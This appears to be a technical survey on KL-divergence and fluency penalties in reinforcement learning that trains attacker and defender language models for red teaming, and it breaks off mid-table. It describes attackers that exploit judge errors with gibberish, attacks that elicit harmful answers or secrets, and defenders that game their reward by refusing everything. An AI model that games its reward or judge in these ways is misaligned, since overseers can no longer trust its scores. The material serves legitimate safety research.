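# KL and fluency penalties on attacker and defender models in red-team reinforcement learning

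## Attackers, defenders and the penalty for leaving a reference model

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before hostile users do. An attack on a language model is usually a piece of text, such as a request or an instruction hidden in a web page the model will read, that draws out behaviour the developers meant to prevent. People can write these attacks by hand, but that is slow and expensive, so *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a second language model to write them. The model that writes the attacks is called the attacker, and the model that answers them is called the defender.

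The attacker usually learns by reinforcement learning. It produces text, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards text that earns higher rewards. In the simplest setup, the defender stays frozen. In co-training, the defender also learns and is rewarded for resisting attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI attacker that trained against a population of learning defenders, and whose attacks were then used to train GPT-5.6.

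Most red-team reinforcement learning methods combine the reward with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen model, usually the one that training started from. Researchers disagree about whether to apply this penalty to the attacker or the defender.

### One training step

A system called Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built, shows the loop in full. One step goes like this:

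1. The training program draws a seed prompt from a pool of 26,000. Half are harmful requests, and half are harmless requests in a similar form (deleting government files versus reading public ones, say).
2. The attacker reasons in private and rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should stay harmful but become stealthier, while a harmless one should stay harmless but look suspicious.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt, reasons in private, and answers.
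4. A judge, here a 7-billion-parameter classifier named WildGuard, gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. The labels become rewards. The defender gains by answering harmlessly and by refusing only the harmful prompts, and the attacker's score on both counts is the defender's with the sign reversed. (The attacker also earns a bonus for preserving the seed's intent, and both earn one for correct formatting.) The program then adjusts the weights so that text with a good score becomes more probable.

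Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both the attacker and the defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is already unsafe as a defender. Their system, AdvGame, uses separate models. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, the defender answers each version twice, and the judge only has to pick the better of two candidates, which language models do more reliably than assigning scores. GPT-Red's attacker can also try drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting one. Wallace and colleagues give the final attack a reward of zero if it breaks the rules of the exercise.

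### What happens with reward alone

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a penalty, the model that maximizes expected reward would put all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, or share it among several if they tie. This follows from the goal itself, so it would hold even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search were exhaustive.

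Red teaming aims to find many faults, but an attacker that has found one working prompt gains nothing by looking for another. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) describe how training reinforces the first few successes until the attacker's output is nearly deterministic. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender and sorted its attacks into 35 known tactics, 86.3% fell under a single tactic. When the defender trained alongside the attacker, no tactic exceeded 30%. Even with co-training, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers facing only one defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks.

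Gibberish has a different cause. The reward usually comes from a learned model, and learned models make mistakes, especially on text unlike their training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the standard reason for a penalty, because a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. In red teaming, the attacker can exploit two learned models, the judge and the defender. Most possible strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) are not language, and some may well trigger errors in one or the other. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed prompts because those represent failures that real users could encounter.

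The defender's answers can turn to gibberish as well. Paulus and colleagues argue that a strictly zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy, because it wins whenever it makes the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. They therefore changed the reward so that the attacker has to get the defender to comply on harmful seeds and refuse on harmless ones.

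The defender can also exploit its reward, by refusing everything. This would be a perfect policy if every training prompt were an attack, so Liu and colleagues include harmless seeds. Ordinary skill is harder to protect because a safety reward doesn't measure it. After self-play, their 14-billion-parameter model resisted attacks far better, but its win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, a test of everyday instruction following, fell from 36.9 to 21.0, even though the training objective included a KL penalty. However, a variant without private reasoning scored 37.7 on the same test.

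### The measures

A policy, written π(y | x), is a language model seen as a probability distribution: for a given input x it assigns a probability to every text y it might produce. The reference model, π_ref, is a second policy whose weights never change. Take a toy attacker that can write only two prompts, A and B. Its policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5. (Logarithms here are natural ones, so the unit is the nat.)

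**Entropy** measures how random a policy is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$$

The reference, a fair coin, has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while the attacker's is only 0.33. An entropy bonus rewards a model for keeping its entropy high.

**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual definition, which in the present notation is

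$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

For the toy attacker this is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters and KL is not strictly a distance. The penalty averages the log ratio over texts that the trained policy writes. It therefore penalizes the policy more for often writing text that is unlikely under the reference than for no longer writing text that is likely under it.

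The exact KL divergence is a sum over every text the model could produce, which is too many to compute. Lambert's *Lecture 10* explains that, in practice, the program samples a text from the policy, looks up the log-probability of each token under both the policy and the reference model, and adds up the differences. The estimate from a single sample can be negative, even though the true divergence cannot.

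**Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

where T is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. For a real case, Liu and colleagues report that attacks from their attacker-only training had a perplexity of 8.62 under the base model, and attacks from self-play 24.74. That corresponds to a typical token probability of about 12% in the first case and 4% in the second. They read the rise as a sign of novelty. A high perplexity alone cannot settle that, since gibberish would raise it too.

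A fluency penalty lowers the attacker's reward for text to which a fixed language model assigns low probability (high perplexity). A KL penalty instead depends on how the attacker's probabilities differ from a reference model's. If both models assign a strange prompt the same low probability, it incurs no KL penalty but still receives the full fluency penalty.

The penalty coefficient β sets how much reward a model loses for moving away from its reference. Suppose a prompt earns a reward of 1, and the attacker is 55 times as likely to produce it as the reference is, a log-ratio of 4 nats. With β = 0.1, the net score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With β = 0.5, it is −1, and training would push the attacker away from a prompt that works.

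### The shared objective

With these pieces the training goal takes one line for each player. Paulus and colleagues write it for both. In slightly simplified notation, with s for the seed, x for the attacker's prompt and y for the defender's answer, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\pi_A}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_A(s,x,y) - \beta_A \log\frac{\pi_A(x\mid s)}{\pi_{A,ref}(x\mid s)}\right]$$

and the defender solves

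$$\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_D(s,x,y) - \beta_D \log\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi_{D,ref}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over seeds, prompts and answers, and the average of each log-ratio is exactly the KL divergence. Paulus and colleagues use a single β, but the mathematics doesn't require β_A and β_D to be equal, and separate symbols make the role of each penalty easier to see. Setting β_A to zero removes the attacker's penalty for leaving its reference model, and setting β_D to zero does the same for the defender. If the defender is frozen, the second line disappears, leaving the objective that Hong and colleagues start from.

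The attacker's penalty applies to unusual prompts, and the defender's applies to unusual answers. The defender's penalty is averaged over the prompts the attacker currently writes, so it doesn't directly limit how the defender's answers may change on ordinary requests that never come up in training.

### The algorithms

Four algorithms recur in this literature, and they differ partly in where they put the penalty.

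- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) compares each result with the prediction of a second network, the critic, and caps how far one update can move any token's probability. The KL charge goes into the reward token by token, while the judge's score usually arrives at the end of the text.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no critic: it samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. The KL term goes directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises.
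- **REINFORCE++**, from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, also does without a critic, but it normalises scores over the whole training batch and, in its basic form, keeps the KL charge in the reward. Self-RedTeam uses it.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) needs no numerical reward. It learns from pairs in which a judge preferred one text to the other, and both β and the reference model are built into its loss. One version of AdvGame uses it.

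*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that a KL penalty on every token accumulates over a long answer, so PPO's version may discourage length as well as drift from the reference model. PPO also caps each update, separately from the KL penalty. The cap limits change relative to a recent version of the policy, so many small updates can still move the model far from its starting point.

### Where the penalty came from

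The penalty for leaving a reference model is older than large language models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory that studies agents that seek reward but are penalized for departing from some prior way of behaving. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on existing melodies, froze a copy of it, and then used reinforcement learning to teach a second copy some rules of music theory, with a penalty for departing from the frozen copy. The rules described good music only partly, and the frozen copy supplied what they left out. They used the same method for strings that describe molecules.

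They also tried a simpler reward that adds the log-probability of each note under the frozen network to the task score, which is close to what a fluency penalty does. The optimal policy under this reward is deterministic and always takes the single best next note. The full KL version adds an entropy term, so its optimal policy stays random.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the penalty to training on human judgements. It acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy in the region where the learned reward is still valid. In their style tasks, where raters judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. They wrote that optimising a sentiment score without the penalty would produce incoherent text. The method became standard for chatbots, and Perez and colleagues used it in red teaming to stop the attacker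 collapsing onto one successful prompt. Korbak and colleagues later showed that the best policy under the penalty is the reference model reweighted towards high reward.

Lambert reports that, outside red teaming, many recipes for reasoning models and agents have dropped the KL penalty, including those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models. In a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert worked on, a small KL term made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version omitted it. One reason recipes are dropping the penalty is that programs can often check the results of these tasks, which makes the rewards harder to exploit. This applies only partly to red teaming. A program can check the outcome of some GPT-Red tasks, such as whether the defender revealed a secret PIN, but a learned model usually still judges whether an answer is harmful.

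### What is in dispute

The first disagreement is over β_A. Paulus and colleagues want to keep the attacker close to its reference model because the penalty limits the search to human-readable text, which is more tractable than searching all token strings. *PISmith* (2026), a method for attacking defences against hidden instructions, replaces the KL term with a plain entropy bonus, on the grounds that its general-purpose reference model contains no information about effective attacks and staying near it hinders the discovery of new ones. Hong and colleagues keep the penalty and add an entropy bonus and rewards for novelty. Wallace and colleagues use a hard filter that rejects jailbreak attempts that do not resemble plausible user conversations.

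Anchoring the defender seems easier to justify, since its reference is usually a competent assistant whose abilities are worth keeping. But that assistant also falls for attacks, and the AlpacaEval result above suggests that a penalty in the objective may not preserve its abilities anyway. Liu and colleagues recovered the lost score, reaching 38.1, by adding supervised training on the original model's own answers. It is unclear how much the KL term contributes once that data is included.

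Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, the defender's answer to any prompt is safe according to the judge. Their theorem uses only the judge's score as the payoff, although their training also includes a KL term. Paulus and colleagues put a penalty in both players' objectives and argue that this makes the equilibrium unique. That equilibrium may still be unsafe, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model may outweigh what the defender gains by giving up some harmful answers.

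## How the coefficient sets the balance between reward and natural text

While the defender and the judge stay fixed, an attacker with a KL penalty has exactly one best policy, and a short formula gives it. Write R(x) for the average reward that prompt x earns, and leave out the seed to keep the notation short:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_{ref}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

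The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each prompt by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z so that the results add up to one. Halving β squares the reward factor. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) contains a compact proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

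$$R(x) = \beta\log\pi^*(x) - \beta\log\pi_{ref}(x) + \beta\log Z$$

Putting this in place of R in the attacker's objective cancels the reference model's terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy now appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The objective is therefore highest at π = π*, and for any other policy it is lower by β times that policy's divergence from π*.

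The rearranged formula also shows why the attacker settles at the optimum. There, each prompt's net score, its reward minus β times its log-ratio, equals β log Z, so the attacker gains nothing by moving probability from one prompt to another. Away from the optimum, a prompt's net score falls as the attacker generates it more often, whereas a fixed reward would stay the same.

### Three prompts

Suppose the attacker can write only three prompts. The reference model gives an ordinary question a probability of 0.9, a fluent attack 0.0999, and a string of gibberish 0.0001. The ordinary question earns a reward of 0.05 and the fluent attack 0.6. The gibberish happens to trigger an error in the judge and earns 1.0. The best policy at four values of β is then:

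| β | Ordinary question | Fluent attack | Gibberish | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 16.1% | 0.02% | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 36.4% | 63.2% | 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 91.6% | 5.0% | 0.60 | 2.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.004% | 25.1% | 74.9% | 0.90 | 6.91 |

At β = 1, the attacker has barely changed. At 0.1 it mostly writes the fluent attack, which is roughly what a red team wants, and at 0.05 it mostly writes gibberish. The average reward in the table rises each time β falls, so someone watching only the reward curve would see steady improvement.

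The gibberish overtakes the fluent attack where the two products of probability and reward factor are equal. Solving for β gives the gap in reward divided by the gap in log-probability:

$$\beta = \frac{1.0 - 0.6}{\log 0.0999 - \log 0.0001} = \frac{0.4}{6.91} \approx 0.058$$

The right β depends on how much the judge overrates gibberish and how improbable gibberish is under the reference model, neither of which is known before training. The transition between natural text and gibberish is also steep, because β is inside an exponential. At β = 0.02, the gibberish gets more than 99.999% of the probability.

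A policy trained with a KL penalty can still collapse onto a few attacks, although the penalty is often said to prevent this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives every option some probability as long as the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but that probability can be as low as one in a million. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the optimal policy is itself concentrated. Equal rewards are another such setting. If two attacks work equally well and the reference model finds one of them nine times as likely, the optimal policy keeps that nine-to-one ratio at every β. The penalty preserves the reference model's variety along with its biases, and does not make equally successful attacks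 equally likely.

To prevent mode collapse, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Without a KL term, this rule would prevent collapse onto one of the three prompts but would still give the gibberish a probability of 61%.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran long enough with a flexible enough model. A run of a few hundred steps may stop well short. In co-training R also changes whenever the defender does, so π* is only the best reply to the current defender. (The same formula holds for the defender, with answers in place of prompts.)

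### What a perplexity penalty leaves out

KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = -\sum_x \pi(x)\log\pi_{ref}(x) \;-\; H(\pi)$$

The sum is the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the reference model finds the attacker's texts on average. H(π) is the attacker's own entropy. At the β = 0.1 optimum above, the cross-entropy is 2.575 nats and the entropy 0.344, which leaves a KL divergence of 2.231. A KL penalty therefore charges the attacker for improbable text and pays it for staying random. (Some critics of the penalty want to keep only the payment for randomness.)

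A perplexity penalty keeps only the cross-entropy term of the KL penalty. In its simplest form, it adds β log π_ref(x) to the reward, much like the simpler reward that Jaques and colleagues tried on melodies. The total is still a fixed reward, so the best policy again puts all its probability on the prompt with the highest total.

With β = 0.1, the totals are 0.04 for the ordinary question, 0.37 for the fluent attack and 0.08 for the gibberish, so the fluent attack gets all the probability. With β = 0.05, they are 0.04, 0.48 and 0.54, so the gibberish gets it all. The gibberish and the fluent attack tie at β = 0.058, as under the KL penalty, because the condition for a tie is the same, but here all the probability jumps from one to the other at that point. Above β = 0.25, the ordinary question gets all the probability. Dividing the log-probability by the text's length, or exponentiating it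 to get perplexity, changes the totals and may change which text has the highest, but that text still gets all the probability unless two tie exactly.

A perplexity penalty can therefore keep an attacker's text natural, but it can't keep the text varied on its own. One advantage of the penalty is that anyone with the reference model can compute it without access to the attacker.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

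So far we have assumed that training follows the exact gradient of the objective, the direction in which a small change of the weights improves the objective fastest. In practice, training programs estimate this direction from sampled texts, and the usual estimator in GRPO-style training gives a different direction.

Three estimators are in common use, under names that go back to a blog post by John Schulman. For a text x that the policy has written, they are

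$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{ref}(x)}, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{ref}(x)}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{ref}(x)} + \frac{\pi_{ref}(x)}{\pi(x)} - 1$$

The plain log-ratio, k1, has the right average but can be negative for a single text. The extra terms in k3 average to zero and usually cancel much of the noise, so k3 also has the right average but is usually less noisy. k3 is also never negative, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives this as the reason many training frameworks prefer it.

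Suppose the three-prompt attacker has moved half its probability onto the gibberish prompt and split the other half between the other two prompts in the reference model's proportions. A gibberish sample then gives k1 = 8.5 and k3 = 7.5, while a sample of either other prompt gives k1 = −0.7 and k3 = 0.3. Both k1 and k3 average 3.9 nats over the attacker's samples, which is the true KL divergence.

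The problem arises when the program differentiates the estimate. A change in the weights alters the average of k3 by changing the value of k3 for each text and by changing which texts the attacker writes. The exact gradient is the sum of these two effects. An estimator in the loss contributes only the first, because automatic differentiation does not differentiate through the sampling step, while an estimator in the reward contributes only the second, because the program treats each text's reward as a constant.

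For k1 the first effect averages to zero, so k1 in the reward gives the whole gradient and k1 in the loss gives none of it. For k3 in the loss, Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\nabla k_3\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi_{ref}(x)}{\pi(x)}\nabla\log\pi(x)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{ref}}\left[\nabla\log\pi(x)\right] = \nabla D_{KL}(\pi_{ref}\,\|\,\pi)$$

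The ratio turns an average over the attacker's texts into an average over the reference model's texts, which swaps the two distributions in the KL formula. (Papers disagree about which order to call "forward" and which "reverse", so checking the formula is safer.) All of the restraint comes from the terms Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying those terms by any constant would keep the estimate correct on average but multiply the restraint by the same constant, so Tang and Munos call the effect incidental and the practice a bug.

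The swapped divergence measures whether the attacker still writes what the reference model writes, and is barely affected by what else the attacker writes. For the half-gibberish attacker, it is 0.69 nats, against 3.9 for the intended divergence. If the gibberish were a hundred thousand times rarer under the reference model, the intended penalty would rise to 9.7 nats and the swapped one would stay at 0.69. It stays there because the attacker has halved the probability of all other text, which gives a divergence of the logarithm of 2.

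The exact KL gradient and the k3 loss can move training in opposite directions. A language model computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. At the half-gibberish policy, the reward pushes the gibberish's raw score up with a strength of 0.22. With β = 0.1, the exact KL gradient pushes it down with a strength of 0.23, so the attacker starts to produce less gibberish. The k3 loss pushes it down with a strength of only 0.05, so the attacker continues to produce more.

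It carries on until it reaches the swapped penalty's own optimum, which Tang and Munos give as

$$\pi^*_{swap}(x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{ref}(x)}{\lambda - R(x)}$$

where λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For the three prompts at β = 0.1, this gives 88% gibberish, 9.5% ordinary question and 2.5% fluent attack, where the intended penalty gave 5% gibberish. Raising β to 0.5 still leaves 40% gibberish, against 0.06% under the intended penalty.

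*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same optimum and bounds how far it collapses onto the best-rewarded strategy. That strategy takes a share of at least 1 − ε once its lead in reward, divided by β, exceeds (1 − q)/ε, where q is its probability under the reference model. With a lead of 0.4 and β = 0.1, the gibberish takes at least 75%. Because q is already tiny, lowering it further barely changes the bound, even though the penalty is meant to penalize text that is improbable under the reference model.

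### Where the penalty enters, and what tests found

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried k1 and k3 in both places. They trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Exact gradient; stable training | Zero gradient on average; unstable in several runs |
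| k3 | Exact gradient minus the swapped one; partial or complete collapse at every β | Swapped gradient, token by token; stable training |

The collapse of k3 in the reward makes sense because the two divergences are almost equal close to the reference model, so their difference leaves almost no penalty. Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss at β = 0.05. The relative margins were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. Placing either estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the exact gradient, and in a further test those versions also beat k3 in the loss alone.

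Other derivations and experiments mostly agree. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same gradients for k1 and k3, and confirms Tang and Munos's finding that k2 has the wrong average but gives the right gradient when placed in the loss. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), only k2 trained stably, while k3 caused gradient spikes and k1 in the loss let the model drift without limit. k3 may have been unstable there because it was applied to whole texts, where the ratio inside it can become enormous, whereas Shah and colleagues applied it to single tokens.

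The choice between putting k3 in the loss and using the correct KL gradient matters more when the policy is far from its reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and it stayed near its reference, the two methods gave about the same reward for the same KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it started far from. The correct gradient closed the gap steadily, while k3 made little progress. An attacker that keeps its reference model's style but shifts its topics is probably closer to the first case. An attacker drifting towards gibberish is in the second case, where the KL penalty matters most.

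None of these tests measured gibberish in red teaming. They all used mathematics, code or imitation, where nonsense cannot fool a judge. They do establish the direction of the gradient, and the 88% figure shows how that could affect an attacker.

Red-team systems differ on this choice. Self-RedTeam uses k1 in the reward. In Liu and colleagues' formula, each token's credit is the game's reward minus β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the text. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that trains a separate attacker and defender with GRPO. AdvGRPO places k3 in the loss for both, with β = 0.1 for the attacker and 0.05 for the defender.

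Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO also apply the KL penalty differently within a text. If an opening word leads into twenty strange ones, Self-RedTeam penalizes it for all twenty, while AdvGRPO's token-level loss penalizes it only for its own improbability. Tang and Munos show that a token-level loss gives at best part of the gradient of the whole text's KL, and in their imitation test the whole-text versions closed the gap faster. However, AdvGRPO's judge also scores each attack prompt for coherence, which directly lowers the reward for gibberish, so natural-looking attacks from this system are weak evidence of how well its KL term works.

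A third arrangement uses a mixing weight, α. Perez and colleagues minimised α times the KL penalty plus (1 − α) times the reinforcement learning loss, with α set to 0.3, 0.35 or 0.4. Dividing by 1 − α gives the equivalent KL coefficients when the reinforcement learning loss has a weight of 1, which are about 0.43, 0.54 and 0.67.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its target. At each step, it computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, whereas k1 uses only the token drawn. AdvGRPO takes two gradient steps on each batch, so the second step uses texts from a slightly older policy. Shah and colleagues note that none of their four settings gives the exact gradient in that case. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how to reweight the samples to recover it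 in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*.

### Why β values do not carry over between papers

A β of 0.1 in one paper and 0.1 in another can mean very different amounts of restraint.

The optimum depends only on R/β, the ratio of the reward to the KL coefficient, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. AdvGRPO's judge gives scores between 0 and 1. Perez and colleagues used −log(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. That reward is 4.6 at 99% certainty and 9.2 at 99.99%, with no upper limit. If it were rescaled to equal 1 at 99% certainty, their coefficient of 0.43 would be equivalent to about 0.09.

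Normalisation also changes the penalty's effective strength. GRPO divides each reward's distance from its group's average by the group's standard deviation. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.4, a coefficient β of 0.1 acts like 0.04 on the original reward scale. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, it acts like 0.005. The penalty is therefore weakest when all the attempts earn nearly the same score, and its strength varies during training even with a fixed β. The conversion is less direct in AdvGRPO, which normalises several scores separately and then normalises their sum. Self-RedTeam subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalising, which rescales both and preserves their ratio.

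An implementation may sum the per-token log-ratios over a text or average them. For a 50-token prompt with one reward for the whole text, an averaged penalty with β = 0.1 is as strong as a summed penalty with β = 0.002. Although AdvGRPO's loss divides the KL term by the number of tokens, it divides the reward term by the same number, so the balance between them is the same as with a summed penalty.

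A penalty summed over tokens can grow large in a long text. If each token drifts by 0.2 nats, the total is 2 nats for a 10-token question and 100 nats for a 500-token answer. At β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 10, while the reward may be at most 1. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves more generally that when a policy deviates on a fixed fraction of its tokens, the summed penalty grows at least in proportion to length. The same β therefore constrains an attacker that writes at length, or reasons before it writes, much more tightly than one that asks a single question. This is also a reason to set β separately for the attacker and the defender if their texts differ in length.

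The effect of a given β also depends on the reference model and the KL estimator. Perez and colleagues first fine-tuned their attacker on questions that had already drawn offensive replies, then measured KL from that model. An attacker whose reference model already writes attacks can get the same result while diverging less from it. When the k3 estimator is in the loss, as in AdvGRPO, β weights a different divergence.

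A more informative comparison would set the reward reached against the KL reached, in nats per text. Ziegler and colleagues came close to this in 2019 by fixing a KL target instead of β. Lambert describes a controller that changed β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the measured KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. Runs with different random seeds then ended with about the same KL. Most later work that kept the penalty went back to a small fixed β.

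### When the judge's errors have heavy tails

Reporting the KL is not enough to rule out serious cheating, because a policy can cheat a lot with a small KL. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the reward as true quality plus an error that may be heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the rewards of the reference model's texts are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any reward level and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds that reward level while staying within the limit. Such a policy may be no better in true quality than the reference model.

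When the reward has a heavy tail, a policy can exploit it by very rarely producing outputs with enormous reward. Suppose a reward of a million or more has a probability of one in a trillion under the reference model. A policy that raises this to one in a hundred thousand gains at least 10 in average reward. Its KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, since it behaves like the reference model the rest of the time. With an exponential tail, a reward of a million would have probability e to the power of minus one million, and the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats. In the closed-form optimum, the heavy tail makes the normalizing constant Z infinite for every β, so the formula no longer defines a policy.

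For a red team, this would be an attacker that almost always sends ordinary questions but very occasionally sends a string to which the judge gives an absurdly high score. The average reward would be high and the KL low. Kwa and colleagues prove that selecting texts by conditioning on a very high reward fails in much the same way, under slightly stronger assumptions.

The theorem probably doesn't apply to current judges. It requires rewards that are unbounded, or large enough to behave as if they were, which excludes yes-or-no labels and scores between 0 and 1. Perez and colleagues used an unbounded reward, but for confident classifications it nearly equals the classifier's raw score, so it has heavy tails only if the raw score does. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. The rewards from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written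 by a Llama chat model, which implies light tails. The evidence for that model was less clear on random tokens.

They then searched for token strings that Starling would overrate. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats to its KL divergence from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. By the rule from the three-prompt example, any β above 0.001 favours a fluent text that is a thousand nats more probable than such a string, even if the string's reward is 1 higher. Even a very weak penalty can therefore exclude long random-looking strings. Short or mildly strange prompts are harder to exclude because they are only a few nats less likely than natural ones under the reference model.

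When the reward is bounded, a very small KL limits how much a model can gain by cheating. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of a reward between 0 and 1 can rise by at most the square root of half the KL, so a KL of 0.02 nats allows a rise of at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1 and no longer restricts the reward. The attacker in the three-prompt example exceeds 2 nats before β falls to 0.1.

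## The case for keeping the attacker close to a language model

Researchers penalize the attacker for straying from a language model because they want it to find faults that users might run into. They also expect the penalty to stop the attacker from repeating one successful prompt, and to keep the search among texts where attacks are common enough to find.

### Attacks that users might send

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the longest argument for realistic attacks. They argue that an attack made of ordinary text is more likely than a strange one to come up in normal use, and that a filter that blocks high-perplexity text will miss it. They add that it makes a better training example, because models seem to learn more from low-perplexity data during pre-training.

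Their method comes from adaptive stress testing, which engineers use on self-driving cars and robots to find failures that are likely to happen, as opposed to the worst failure imaginable. The defender is a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Each exchange starts from a harmless passage s taken from a Reddit conversation. The attacker adds a continuation x, the defender adds a continuation y, and this repeats for three turns. The reward for a turn is

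$$R = \alpha\,u(y) + \zeta\,u(x,y) + \frac{\gamma}{T}\log p_D(x\mid s)$$

u is the probability, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, that a text is unsafe. The first term scores the defender's text alone, and the second scores the attacker's and defender's texts together, since two harmless texts can be harmful in combination. The last term is the average log-probability of the attacker's T tokens under the defender, which equals the negative logarithm of their perplexity. Hardy and colleagues set α to 1 and ζ to 0.5, so a certainly unsafe exchange adds 1.5 to the reward. With γ = 0.25, the value in their main comparison, multiplying the perplexity by 2.7 lowers the reward by 0.25.

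In ASTPrompter, the attacker writes two continuations at each turn, and training favours the one with the higher reward. The training method is IPO (identity preference optimisation), a relative of DPO. IPO keeps the attacker near its reference model, the checkpoint it started from, and ASTPrompter adds a fluency penalty.

Hardy and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1 8B and compared their attacker with four alternatives. One was the same model without tuning, and another was the model fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. The other two were AdvPrompter, which trains an attacker only on its own successful prompts, and BAD, a set of prompts that people wrote to provoke chatbots.

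| Attacker | Mean log-perplexity | Unsafe defender text | Unsafe exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
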